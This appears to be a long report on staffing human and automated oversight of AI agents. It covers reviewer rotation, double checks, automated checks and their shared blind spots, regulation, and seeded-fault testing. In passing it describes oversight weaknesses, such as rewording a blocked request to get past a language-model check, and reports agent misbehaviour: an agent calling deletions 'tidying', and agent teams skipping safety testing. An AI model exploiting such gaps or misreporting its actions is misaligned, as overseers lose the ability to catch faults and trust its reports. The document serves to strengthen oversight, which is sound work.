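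The contrast makes sense because a new partner still has the files and most of the team, and so can question old decisions without learning everything from scratch. A new firm starts without much of that knowledge. The two studies covered different countries and measured quality differently, so they don't prove that changing one person is better, but I would be much more comfortable rotating one reviewer out of a team than handing the entire job to a new contractor.

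### New to the agent, the company or the colleague

Suppose Carla falls ill and three people could take her night shift. Dev has overseen the same agent at another company. Eva has worked in this company's accounts department for years but has never overseen an agent. Farid knows the agent and the company but has never worked with Ana.

At midnight the agent asks to tidy up a folder of old invoices. Dev knows that this agent tends to describe deletions as tidying, so he checks what the command does. He may still approve it, because the screen doesn't show that the auditors need those invoices in March. Eva knows about the auditors but may believe that tidying means moving files. Farid can spot both problems, unless Ana wrote in her handover that the folder is "probably fine". Unlike her regular colleagues, he doesn't know that when Ana writes "probably" she hasn't looked.

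Dev, Eva and Farid have different needs, which calling them all substitutes would obscure. Dev needs a list of data that nobody may delete, Eva needs practice with the agent, and Farid needs to ask Ana one question before she leaves.

Seeded tests can show which kind of knowledge substitutes lack. An organisation could plant some faults that are visible in the request itself and others that only someone familiar with the company would recognise. Suppose regular reviewers catch 75% of both kinds, and substitutes catch 73% of the first and 35% of the second. More general training would do the substitutes little good, but a page of local rules might help a lot. The tests should come in the substitute's first few shifts, because the locum and emergency studies leave that period unclear.

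Of the three kinds of unfamiliarity, a lack of local knowledge has the best evidence that it matters, mainly from research on surgeons. Unfamiliarity with a colleague probably matters less for AI oversight than in a cockpit. Two pilots work together continuously, but someone approving an agent's commands usually decides alone and depends on colleagues only at handovers or when asking for a second opinion. The NASA result applies better to a pair of reviewers who watch a system together through an emergency.

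### Rotating people who review AI-written code

Rotation might counter the rise in approvals among the GitHub reviewers described earlier. If people become less critical of an agent's code as they see more of it, a company could reassign them before that happens. Whether this would work depends on what they have become used to.

A reviewer may have got used to one project, or to approving AI-written code in general. The GitHub data don't show which. Moving to another project should help if the reviewer has got used to the old one. If they have got used to approving AI-written code, they will take the habit with them, and the company will lose their knowledge of the old project without any benefit. A period of writing code or reviewing code written by people would then be a better change.

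There is clearer evidence that reviewers are less effective just after they move. Amiangshu Bosu, Michaela Greiler and Christian Bird analysed 1.5 million review comments at Microsoft in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015). The share of a reviewer's comments that were useful rose sharply during their first year at the company and then levelled off. People had written the code, and a useful comment isn't the same as a caught fault, but the result suggests that reviewers take months to learn what matters in a company's code.

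How often to rotate reviewers depends on how quickly they learn and how quickly they habituate. Suppose a new reviewer catches 50% of faults in the first week, 60% in the second and 70% in the third, then loses one percentage point every week after that.

| Reviewer changes every | Average catch rate |
|---|---|
| week | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 62% |
| 8 weeks | 64% |
| 12 weeks | 64% |
| 26 weeks | 58% |

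Any interval between about 6 and 12 weeks gives nearly the same result, so the company wouldn't need to find the exact optimum. Rotating every week is worse than rotating every six months. If learning the code takes most of a year, as the Microsoft data suggest it might, nobody would ever get good at it with a rotation every eight weeks.

A blanket rule to rotate reviewers of AI-written code would be premature, because nobody appears to have tested whether rotation raises the catch rate. A company with many projects could test this fairly cheaply. It could choose half of its projects at random, replace one reviewer at a time in those, and leave the reviewers of the other projects in place. It could then compare the two groups' catch rates on seeded faults over several months. The comparison should include the weeks just after each change, when rotation is most likely to do harm.

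In the meantime, the audit partners suggest a cheaper way to bring in a new perspective. The regular reviewer stays, and every few weeks someone from another project checks a random sample of the changes that reviewer approved. This can uncover faults already in the code and shows the company whether its regular reviewer has started to miss things, but it won't stop a bad change on the day it arrives.

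## Adding a second reviewer or an automated check

An organisation can try to stop bad changes before they take effect by having two people check each action, as the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric identifications, or by adding an automated check. The second check helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses.

### Why two checks catch less than multiplication predicts

Suppose every reviewer on a team misses 30% of an agent's faults. Two reviewers will both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if the second is an independent check, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss the faults the first missed than any others. Two people can work in separate rooms and still not be independent, because some faults are harder to see than others.

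Suppose half of the faults are easy, and any reviewer misses them 5% of the time. The other half are hard, and any reviewer misses them 55% of the time. The average miss rate is still 30%, but two reviewers will both miss 0.25% of the easy faults (0.05²) and 30.25% of the hard ones (0.55²), for an average of 15.25%.

In general, if m is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault,

chance that both miss = average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

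In the example, this is 0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.1525. A variance can't be negative, so two similar reviewers never do better than multiplication predicts, and they match it only if all faults are equally hard.

The formula comes from software engineering, where Eckhardt and Lee used it in 1985 to explain why programs written by separate teams for the same job tended to fail on the same inputs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied it to the search for faults. A fault the first reviewer missed is probably a hard one (92% likely in the example), so the second reviewer, who would catch 70% of faults chosen at random, catches only 49% of those that get past the first. A third reviewer would catch about 45% of what is left.

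Two reviewers who struggle with different faults can do much better. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. For reviewers A and B,

chance that both miss = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance of their miss rates

The covariance is positive if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults, and negative if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose one reviewer misses 5% of dangerous file deletions and 55% of dangerous network requests, while a colleague misses 55% of the deletions and 5% of the requests. If the two kinds of fault are equally common, each reviewer misses 30% overall, but together they miss only 2.75% (0.05 × 0.55). Stable pattern noise makes the result depend on who is on duty when people work alone, but it is an advantage when reviewers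 with different weaknesses are paired.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. Of these students, 27 read the code and 36 tested what the program did. In the second program, 81% of the readers missed one fault, but only 28% of the testers did. Another fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers.

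| Pair of checks | Faults missed by both, program 1 | Faults missed by both, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although testers were worse than readers on average. On the second program it did better than multiplication predicts (21.7%). But the researchers calculated these figures from students who had worked alone. Real partners know about each other, which can change how carefully they look.

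### When each reviewer relies on the other

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick looked for a similar effect in two-person crews using automated aids. Crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had failed to report, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias reduced how often participants followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

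Two people working independently should have missed fewer failures than one person, so something cancelled the benefit. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured effort directly. Participants had several tasks, including cross-checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. Those with a partner each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures, and both partners together found no more than one person working alone.

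A 25% drop would not usually wipe out the whole benefit. If two people each catch 45% of failures instead of 60%, and their misses are independent, they should still catch about 70% between them. So the partners probably missed many of the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people who were alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

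Hospitals have used double checks for decades, often requiring two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) covers 5,140 doses that nurses gave at a children's hospital while observers watched. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of them. In 92.5% of these, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the second check. The two nurses checked independently for only 36 doses, or 1%.

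Where the hospital required a double check, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with the check as without it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.21. The comparison is weak because only 231 doses lacked a complete double check. It also can't show whether separate checks work, since there were so few of them. Where the check was optional, errors were less common in double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.71), but nurses who choose to double-check may be more careful anyway. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

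Nurses who sign for a second check without really doing it have understandable reasons. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* quotes one nurse as saying that a dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse also got in the way. A company that requires two approvals for every agent action, but doesn't give the second person time to read, should expect that person to sign without checking too.

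There is still little evidence that double checks reduce errors in real wards. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found only three good studies, one of which linked double checks to fewer errors. Results from simulations are more encouraging. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), pairs of nurses detected more errors when they double-checked.

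In a 2026 simulation trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked medicines with planted errors. They caught 66.3% of the errors with a single check and 77.7% when two nurses checked separately. If the two checks had been independent, the pairs would have been expected to catch 88.6%. Only nurses with at least five years' experience improved, from 63.2% to 82.5%. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% with a single check and 67.0% with two, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did worse as the first of two checkers than when checking alone. The value of a second reviewer can therefore depend on who the two people are, so a double check doesn't necessarily remove the differences between shifts.

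A team of AI agents can also fail where a single agent would have succeeded. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had single agents and teams of nine agents write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. With the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. With two of the five models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points.

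Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to try to fix the missed cases they noticed. Across the models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Adding reviewers didn't reliably close it, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and able to change any part of it.

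On a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviour explained the gap less well. All the agents in a team also ran on the same model, so a reviewer may have had the same weaknesses as the agent whose work it checked. The study can't show how much people rely on each other, but it suggests an explanation other than laziness. The agents mostly kept to their assigned parts, and none was assigned the safety of the whole. Two human reviewers could leave the same gap if one checks the code, the other checks the permissions, and each assumes the other has checked whether the action makes sense at all.

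### Whether the second reviewer should see the first decision

A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved an action may look less carefully or be reluctant to disagree. Hiding the first decision, which researchers call blinding, should prevent this. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested both arrangements with about 120 people who searched simulated mammograms for the letter E.

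In the first experiment, nobody saw a partner's marks. People working alone found 39.8% of the letters, and pairs found 70.9%. Cymek points out that this is better than the result expected from two people who work alone, which is about 64%. But people who believed they had a partner also found more individually, at 50% for first inspectors and 46% for second inspectors. Multiplying their miss rates shows that a pair making independent checks would find 72.6%. The actual pairs did slightly worse, as the formula predicts. The shortfall is small, perhaps because the letters differed less in difficulty than real faults do.

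In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, although there were still letters to find. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9, and second inspectors made fewer false alarms than anyone else. In the last quarter, they found 34% of the letters, and people working alone found 36%. Pairs found 67% in that quarter, compared with 70% for the blind pairs in the first experiment. With about 20 people in each group, we can't conclude much from either difference.

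The English breast screening trial described earlier allows a much larger comparison, because some centres hid the first reader's decision from the second and others did not. For women at their first screening, the second reader agreed with a first reader's call for further tests an estimated 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader wanted further tests for about 2.3% of women either way. Centres caught almost the same share of cancers whether decisions were visible (82.6%) or hidden (82.4%).

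Seeing the first decision therefore seems to have led second readers to repeat some false alarms, but not to miss more cancers. This is mildly reassuring for AI oversight, where the greater danger is that the second reviewer copies a wrong approval. But the centres were not assigned at random, and their readers are specialists whose misses get audited. Cymek's earlier experiments suggest that busy people are more easily influenced. Participants who had other tasks at the same time checked much less if they could see a very reliable partner's verdicts, but not if they worked without seeing them.

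There isn't strong evidence that hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second raises the catch rate, but it adds little work when two people check the same action anyway. It also leaves a record of what each person would have decided alone, which an organisation needs to find out whether they miss the same faults. The verdict needs to stay hidden only until the second reviewer has recorded their own, and they should still have the facts from the handover, such as why the agent has a certain permission.

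The organisation also has to decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. If either can stop an action, two reviewers who each wrongly stop 5% of sound actions, as Ana does, could together wrongly stop almost 10%. Sending disagreements to a third person prevents some of these errors, but that person may also overrule a correct refusal.

### What people added to an automated check

An automated check doesn't depend on a colleague and isn't affected by fatigue. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment, one per tester. The published totals are enough to calculate how much the check's catches overlapped with the testers'.

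| | Person caught it | Person missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automated check alone caught 89.0% of the commands. Adding the six that only a person caught raises the total to 89.6%. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the automated check caught, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If they had been equally good at both, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands that the automated check missed were evidently harder for people to catch too.

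The testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% is therefore a poor measure of what they added. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers' 143 catches would have been enough to cover them all if they had caught those commands instead. A company that already has an automated check should judge its reviewers on the faults the check misses.

The table also shows the danger of assuming independence when nobody knows the true number of faults. If the misses of the two checks were independent, the number that both missed could be estimated from the other three cells:

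800 × 6 / 137 ≈ 35

The true number was 110. A company that relied on this estimate would undercount its remaining faults by about two-thirds. Seeded tests avoid this mistake.

The testers were in the position of ordinary users clicking through prompts, so these results don't show that people in general are useless behind an automated check. A trained reviewer with enough time might catch half of what the automated check misses, which would raise the total to about 94.5%. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 116 misses could represent one or two kinds of danger, and the 5% might be quite different for other kinds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that large language models can be unreliable in different ways from people. A careful person might therefore complement an automated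 check, as testers complemented code readers in the railway experiment, though the overlap in Anthropic's data shows that this isn't guaranteed.

However, nobody in Anthropic's experiment knew a machine was checking the same commands, and people who do know may try less hard. Cymek and her colleagues found in 2023 that people inspecting circuit boards spotted fewer defects if they believed a competent robot had already checked the boards, as Gizmodo reported. According to the British Psychological Society, they paid less attention even though they thought they had taken responsibility for the task. This was a short laboratory study, and Cymek expects motivation to drop more during long, routine shifts with little feedback, according to Robohub.

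An automated check also leaves fewer faults for the reviewer to find. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 20 faults, a check that stops 89% of the faults and lets every sound action through would leave about 2 faults among 982 actions. Radiologists find a smaller share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rarer, so a reviewer who sees everything the check has passed may catch a smaller share of faults than the same person would without it. Giving the reviewer only the few requests with the most serious possible consequences would keep their work manageable, but faults wouldn't necessarily be more common among those requests.

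### The same blind spot on every shift

For a company with uneven shifts, the main advantage of the automated check is that it works equally well no matter who is on duty. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in and a model graded the harm, but both favor the automated check.

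But an automated check also gives every shift the same weaknesses. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time until somebody fixes the fault, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. If a bad update makes an agent repeat one dangerous command 100 times, a check that behaves this way and has a catch rate of 89% will miss 11 on average, but in any particular case it will miss either all 100 or none.

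Checks based on language models are somewhat less predictable, because small changes in wording can alter a model's output. The check may therefore catch one version of a dangerous request that appears in several forms, but an agent or attacker also has a reason to try again in different words. Anthropic limits repeated attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so whoever is on duty has to decide about the most troublesome sessions.

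Differences between reviewers become useful when the automated check has a blind spot that lasts for many shifts. Suppose the check misses a certain command, the agent tries it once on each of 20 shifts, and each shift has a different reviewer with the same chance of catching it as the testers had, about 5%. The chance that at least one reviewer notices is then about 65% (1 − 0.948²⁰). That is probably optimistic, since some commands look harmless to almost everyone. The first few attempts will also usually succeed, so this doesn't protect against irreversible harm. But a weak human check can find a lasting weakness that the automated check would never find by itself, provided the reviewer reports it to someone who can fix it.

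Outside testers can find such weaknesses sooner. Anthropic worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the automated check, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. An improvement like this reaches every shift at once, whereas a company with ten reviewers would have to retrain all ten. Any new weakness spreads just as quickly, so the company should repeat its old tests after each update.

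Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A company that follows this advice should choose those changes by a fixed rule, such as reviewing every deletion in a live database. If it asks for human review only when the automated check flags a change, no reviewer will see the dangerous changes the check misses.

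## What laws and duty rules require of the people on watch

A company that uses people to oversee its AI decides almost everything about who is on duty, how long they work and what they must prove beforehand. The EU's AI Act will restrict that freedom only lightly, starting in December 2027. By contrast, American nuclear plants and airlines have rules that set working hours, crew sizes and tests.

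### What the AI Act asks for

The Act divides responsibilities between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

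The last requirement is weaker than it sounds because it concerns what reviewers know about themselves, not how many faults they catch. In the trial that Sánchez reviewed, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority granted on paper may not hold in practice. Advisers in Poland's employment offices had the formal power to overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or even prohibited them from doing so.

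Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so governments can exempt many of the uses where a false match does the most harm.

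The two-person rule guards against false matches but not against missed ones, since nobody has to check the faces that the system failed to match. The article also doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's verdict, and two people who check separately can still make the same mistake.

### When these duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement partly to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing AI systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same new start dates.

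| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market on those dates | The first significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

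A private clinic could therefore keep using a scan-reading tool that came onto the market in 2027, and neither article would apply until the tool's design changed significantly. Many coding agents will probably stay outside the rules altogether, because writing software or moving customer records is not in itself a listed use.

One duty concerning staff already applies. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but the amendment now requires them only to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

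### What the Act leaves open

Suppose Carla oversees an AI that a bank uses to score loan applicants, which is a listed use. She is covering for a colleague after one morning of training and has 400 cases to review in a 12-hour shift. Ana went home without telling her anything. Even after December 2027, the two articles would not clearly forbid any of this. A regulator could argue that Carla lacked the necessary training or support, but would have no maximum workload or minimum handover to compare her shift with.

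Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources but preserves their duties under other laws. For employees, the EU's 2003 Working Time Directive generally requires 11 hours of rest in every 24, which limits a shift to 13 hours, and caps the average working week at 48 hours. It allows many exceptions. The directive is meant to protect workers' health, so a shift can comply with it and still be too long for careful checking.

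The EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to show that a particular reviewer catches faults. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the Act specifically requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, a company could keep all the required logs and still be unable to tell which reviewer approved what.

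*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when a reviewer understands a system well enough. Official guidance may help, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines.

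### Advice from supervisors and draft standards

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers working conditions in more detail. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* recommends healthy working hours, enough time for each review, training on examples of the system's failures, and regular outside audits. It sets no numerical standards and is not legally binding.

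Its best contribution is to show how an employer can undermine a capable reviewer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff had targets for the number of notices and often processed them without proper review. The paper also describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending showed no preference for an AI's fair recommendations over its discriminatory ones and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Checking the reviewer's qualifications would not reveal either problem.

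The EDPS suggests that auditors examine how often people accept a system's output, and mentions Spanish police who followed a domestic violence risk score in 95% of cases. That figure justifies a closer look but doesn't prove automation bias, because careful officers might also follow the score about that often if it was right 95% of the time. The paper also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for term limits or rotation in oversight roles. His aim is to keep overseers impartial, not to help them catch more errors, and the examples are auditors and review panels.

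Supervisory authorities give different advice about seeded tests. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes to test whether people notice them, but only in a test environment, because a planted mistake in real work could cause harm. The EDPS recommends learning from airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see during their normal work. AESIA's concern is reasonable, but a tester can make sure that a planted action never runs, as in Anthropic's experiment, and people are less likely to realise they are being tested when they are doing real work.

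Technical standards could eventually make the Act's general terms more specific. The European draft on human oversight, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents lists reaction times, overload, tests for automation bias, and the independence and competence of people who verify biometric matches. No heading mentions shifts, handovers or substitutes. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it is unlikely to contain detailed rules for a deployer's roster. A separate international draft from ISO/IEC (2025) offers guidance on human oversight for all types of organisation.

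### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the people on watch in much more detail, partly because of the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Two valves that should have been open were closed, which blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and the operators didn't notice for eight minutes. Afterwards the NRC told plants to have outgoing and incoming crews complete and sign handover checklists, and in 1983 it set minimum numbers of licensed operators for each shift.

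In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued guidelines on working hours that nuclear plants could exceed in unusual circumstances. Five years later it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators slept on duty. In 1999 Barry Quigley, a licensed senior operator, petitioned for binding limits, and the NRC came to agree that plants were using the exceptions too freely. Its 2008 rule set binding limits that plants had to follow from October 2009. The rule allows exceptions only to deal with a safety or security problem, and only after a supervisor has assessed the worker face to face.

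An NRC licence covers only the plant it was issued for. An operator who hasn't worked enough shifts in the past quarter must work 40 supervised hours, including a full tour of the plant and a review of the handover procedures, before taking a watch again. Under rules like these, Dev could not have stepped in overnight, having known the agent only from another company.

Handover time doesn't have to count towards the hour limits, so an operator close to the limit has no reason to rush the handover. The minimum crew for a plant with one running reactor is four licensed people on every shift, or 672 hours of work a week. If each person works the maximum average of 54 hours a week, the plant needs at least 13 people, before allowing for leave and training. Unlike the hospitals in the ROSTERS trial, it can't cut hours and leave each shift short of people.

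It is much harder to show that the hour limits made plants safer. Serious accidents are too rare to compare before and after the change, and there seems to be no good study that does this for operators' errors. Limits can give people time to sleep, but they don't relieve the boredom of a quiet night shift or guarantee that people stay alert. The NRC limited guards' hours in 2003, but in 2007 a colleague filmed guards asleep at Peach Bottom.

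### Airline crews

In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had responded wrongly to a warning that the plane was about to stall. Neither pilot had slept properly, and investigators concluded that fatigue probably impaired them, though they couldn't say how much it contributed to the crash. In 2010 Congress ordered new fatigue rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued them in 2011, and they took effect in January 2014.

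| | Nuclear control room operators | Passenger airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Longest duty | 16 hours in any 24 | 9 to 14 hours for a two-pilot crew, depending on start time and number of flights |
| Weekly limit | 72 hours in any 7 days | 60 hours of flight duty in any 7 days |
| Rest | Usually 10 hours between shifts, and 34 hours off in any 9 days | 10 hours before duty, and 30 hours off in any 7 days |
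| Minimum crew | Two senior operators and two operators for one running reactor | Two pilots |
| Recent practice | Five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts per quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days |
| Tests | Yearly operating test, and a written exam at least every two years | Regular checks in a simulator or aircraft |

These are the limits in the 2008 and 2011 rules for normal operations. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025, so later versions may differ.

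The airline rule accounts for both the body clock and workload. A pilot who starts between 7 a.m. and noon may be on duty for 14 hours if the day has only one or two flights, but one who starts just after midnight may work only 9. A pilot who starts at 10 p.m., as Carla does, could work at most 11. When an airline calls in a substitute pilot from short-notice standby, standby and flight duty together may not exceed 16 hours.

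Two pilots may still legally fly together on the day they first meet, but at least one of them must have flown 75 hours of airline service in the type of aircraft they are flying.

There is some evidence that long duty is dangerous. Jeffrey Goode (2003), in *Are Pilots at Risk of Accidents Due to Fatigue?*, found that 20% of American airline accidents involving human error happened after the pilots had been on duty for at least 10 hours, although only 10% of duty time was that late. The accident rate per hour was therefore about 2.25 times as high as earlier in the duty:

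(20% / 10%) / (80% / 90%) = 2.25

Only 55 accidents were available for this comparison, and late hours may differ in other ways, such as more landings in the dark.

The safety record since 2014 doesn't show whether the new limits helped. American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash for almost 16 years after Colgan, but the first five of those years came before the rule took effect. The Colgan pilots had also been on duty for only about nine hours when they crashed, and the new rule would have allowed them 12. The problem was how they had spent the previous night, which duty limits can't control. *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation* (2019), a study for the EU's aviation safety agency, concluded that Europe's duty limits alone do not prevent high fatigue on night flights.

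### Whether the law should regulate rosters

Deployers have a good argument for setting their own rosters. Control rooms resemble one another far more than AI systems do, and the EDPS itself says that no single model of oversight suits every case. A limit that makes sense for someone watching an agent continuously could be pointless for someone who answers three requests a day. It would also have done little to help the English mammogram readers, whose cancer detection did not decline over a batch, or Anthropic's testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

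Detailed rules can also be wrong. After nuclear companies complained that the required days off made scheduling too rigid, the NRC in 2011 let them use the 54-hour weekly average instead. Detailed rules also cost money to follow. The FAA left cargo airlines out of its rule because it expected the costs to exceed the benefits, although cargo pilots get just as tired and often fly at night.

The case for explicit rules is that employers don't bear all the harm from poor oversight. A company pays for every extra reviewer and every delayed request, but it may never learn of a missed fault, and the person harmed may be a loan applicant it has never met. The NRC tried flexible guidelines for more than 20 years, with experienced operators and frequent inspections, before deciding they weren't enough. There is little reason to expect such guidelines to work better at a company that has neither.

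On the present evidence, a single limit on hours for everyone who oversees high-risk AI would be arbitrary. The nuclear rules on recent practice, supervised return and regular testing would transfer better, because a regulator can require them without knowing the right length of a shift. For hours, the FAA's approach is a sensible compromise. It sets default limits but lets an airline use different ones if it can show, with data on its own crews, that they are at least as safe. Under a similar rule, a deployer could use 12-hour night shifts, but it would first have to measure how well its reviewers do at the end of one.

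## Design requirements for oversight that any qualified person can carry out

The people on a roster will always differ in skill, get tired and cover for one another. An organisation can't prevent this, but it can set a minimum standard of oversight and check that every shift meets it. Each requirement in the table comes with a test that the organisation could fail. "Well supported" means that studies of similar work found a benefit, "plausible" means that the evidence is indirect or mixed, and "untested" means that nobody appears to have measured whether the requirement helps.

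| Requirement | How to test it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Every shift reaches a minimum catch rate and stays under a maximum false alarm rate | Compare the weakest shift, not the average, with both limits | Plausible |
| The organisation measures reviewers by person and by hour | Count the planted faults and sound cases that each person has judged at each time of day | Well supported as a way to measure, untested as a way to improve AI oversight |
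| Nobody answers more than a set number of requests per shift | Check that the catch rate late in a shift still meets the minimum | Plausible, but no particular number has good evidence |
| Substitutes qualify on the specific system before they work alone | Give them the regular reviewers' test, including faults that take local knowledge to see | Plausible |
| Outgoing reviewers hand over in writing | Reword a request that one reviewer refused and show it to the next | Well supported in hospitals |
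| Anyone on duty can stop the system | Hold a surprise drill and time it | Plausible |
| A request that nobody answers does not run, where delay is safe | Leave a harmless request unanswered | Untested |
| Irreversible actions need a second, independent check | Measure how many of the first reviewer's misses the second check catches | Plausible, with good results in experiments and little evidence from real work |

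### A minimum for the weakest shift

Suppose a company's day reviewers catch 90% of an agent's faults, its evening reviewers catch 80%, and a substitute who covers nights catches 50%. Half of the faults occur by day, 30% in the evening and 20% at night. The average catch rate is then 79%, so the company would meet a requirement to catch 75% of faults on average, even though half of the faults at night get through.

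The minimum share of faulty actions that every shift must catch should depend on how much damage the company can absorb. If a bad update can cause 100 faulty actions in one shift, and staff can repair 25 of them before customers suffer, every shift has to catch at least 75%. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that setting a minimum doesn't require estimates of how often rare disruptions happen, which an organisation can seldom make from its own history. But the minimum must be paired with a limit on false alarms.

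Oversight may be weakest when an automated check is out of service. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that choose how much to spend on maintaining their staff's checking skills. The organisation with the best automated check detected 99.3% of errors while the check worked, but only 21.5% when the check first failed, because human practice had no longer seemed worth the money. With a weaker automated check, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These results are simulated, but the risk is realistic enough that a company with a good automated check should also test its reviewers with the check switched off.

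### How many tests are enough

If a reviewer's true catch rate is p, the chance of catching n seeded faults in a row is pⁿ, assuming that the faults are equally hard and one result doesn't affect the next. To support a catch rate of at least p with 95% confidence, the run has to be long enough that someone with a rate of exactly p would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a minimum catch rate of 75%, 11 catches in a row are enough, because 0.75¹¹ is 0.042, which is below the 0.05 cutoff. Ten are too few, because 0.75¹⁰ is 0.056. A minimum of 95% requires 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048).

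A short test that allows no misses fails many good reviewers. Someone who catches 90% of faults would pass an 11-fault test only 31% of the time. Longer tests that allow a few misses are fairer, and passing any of the four tests below supports a catch rate of at least 75% with 95% confidence.

| Seeded faults | Misses allowed | Passes if true rate is 75% | Passes if it is 80% | Passes if it is 90% |
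|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 4% | 9% | 31% |
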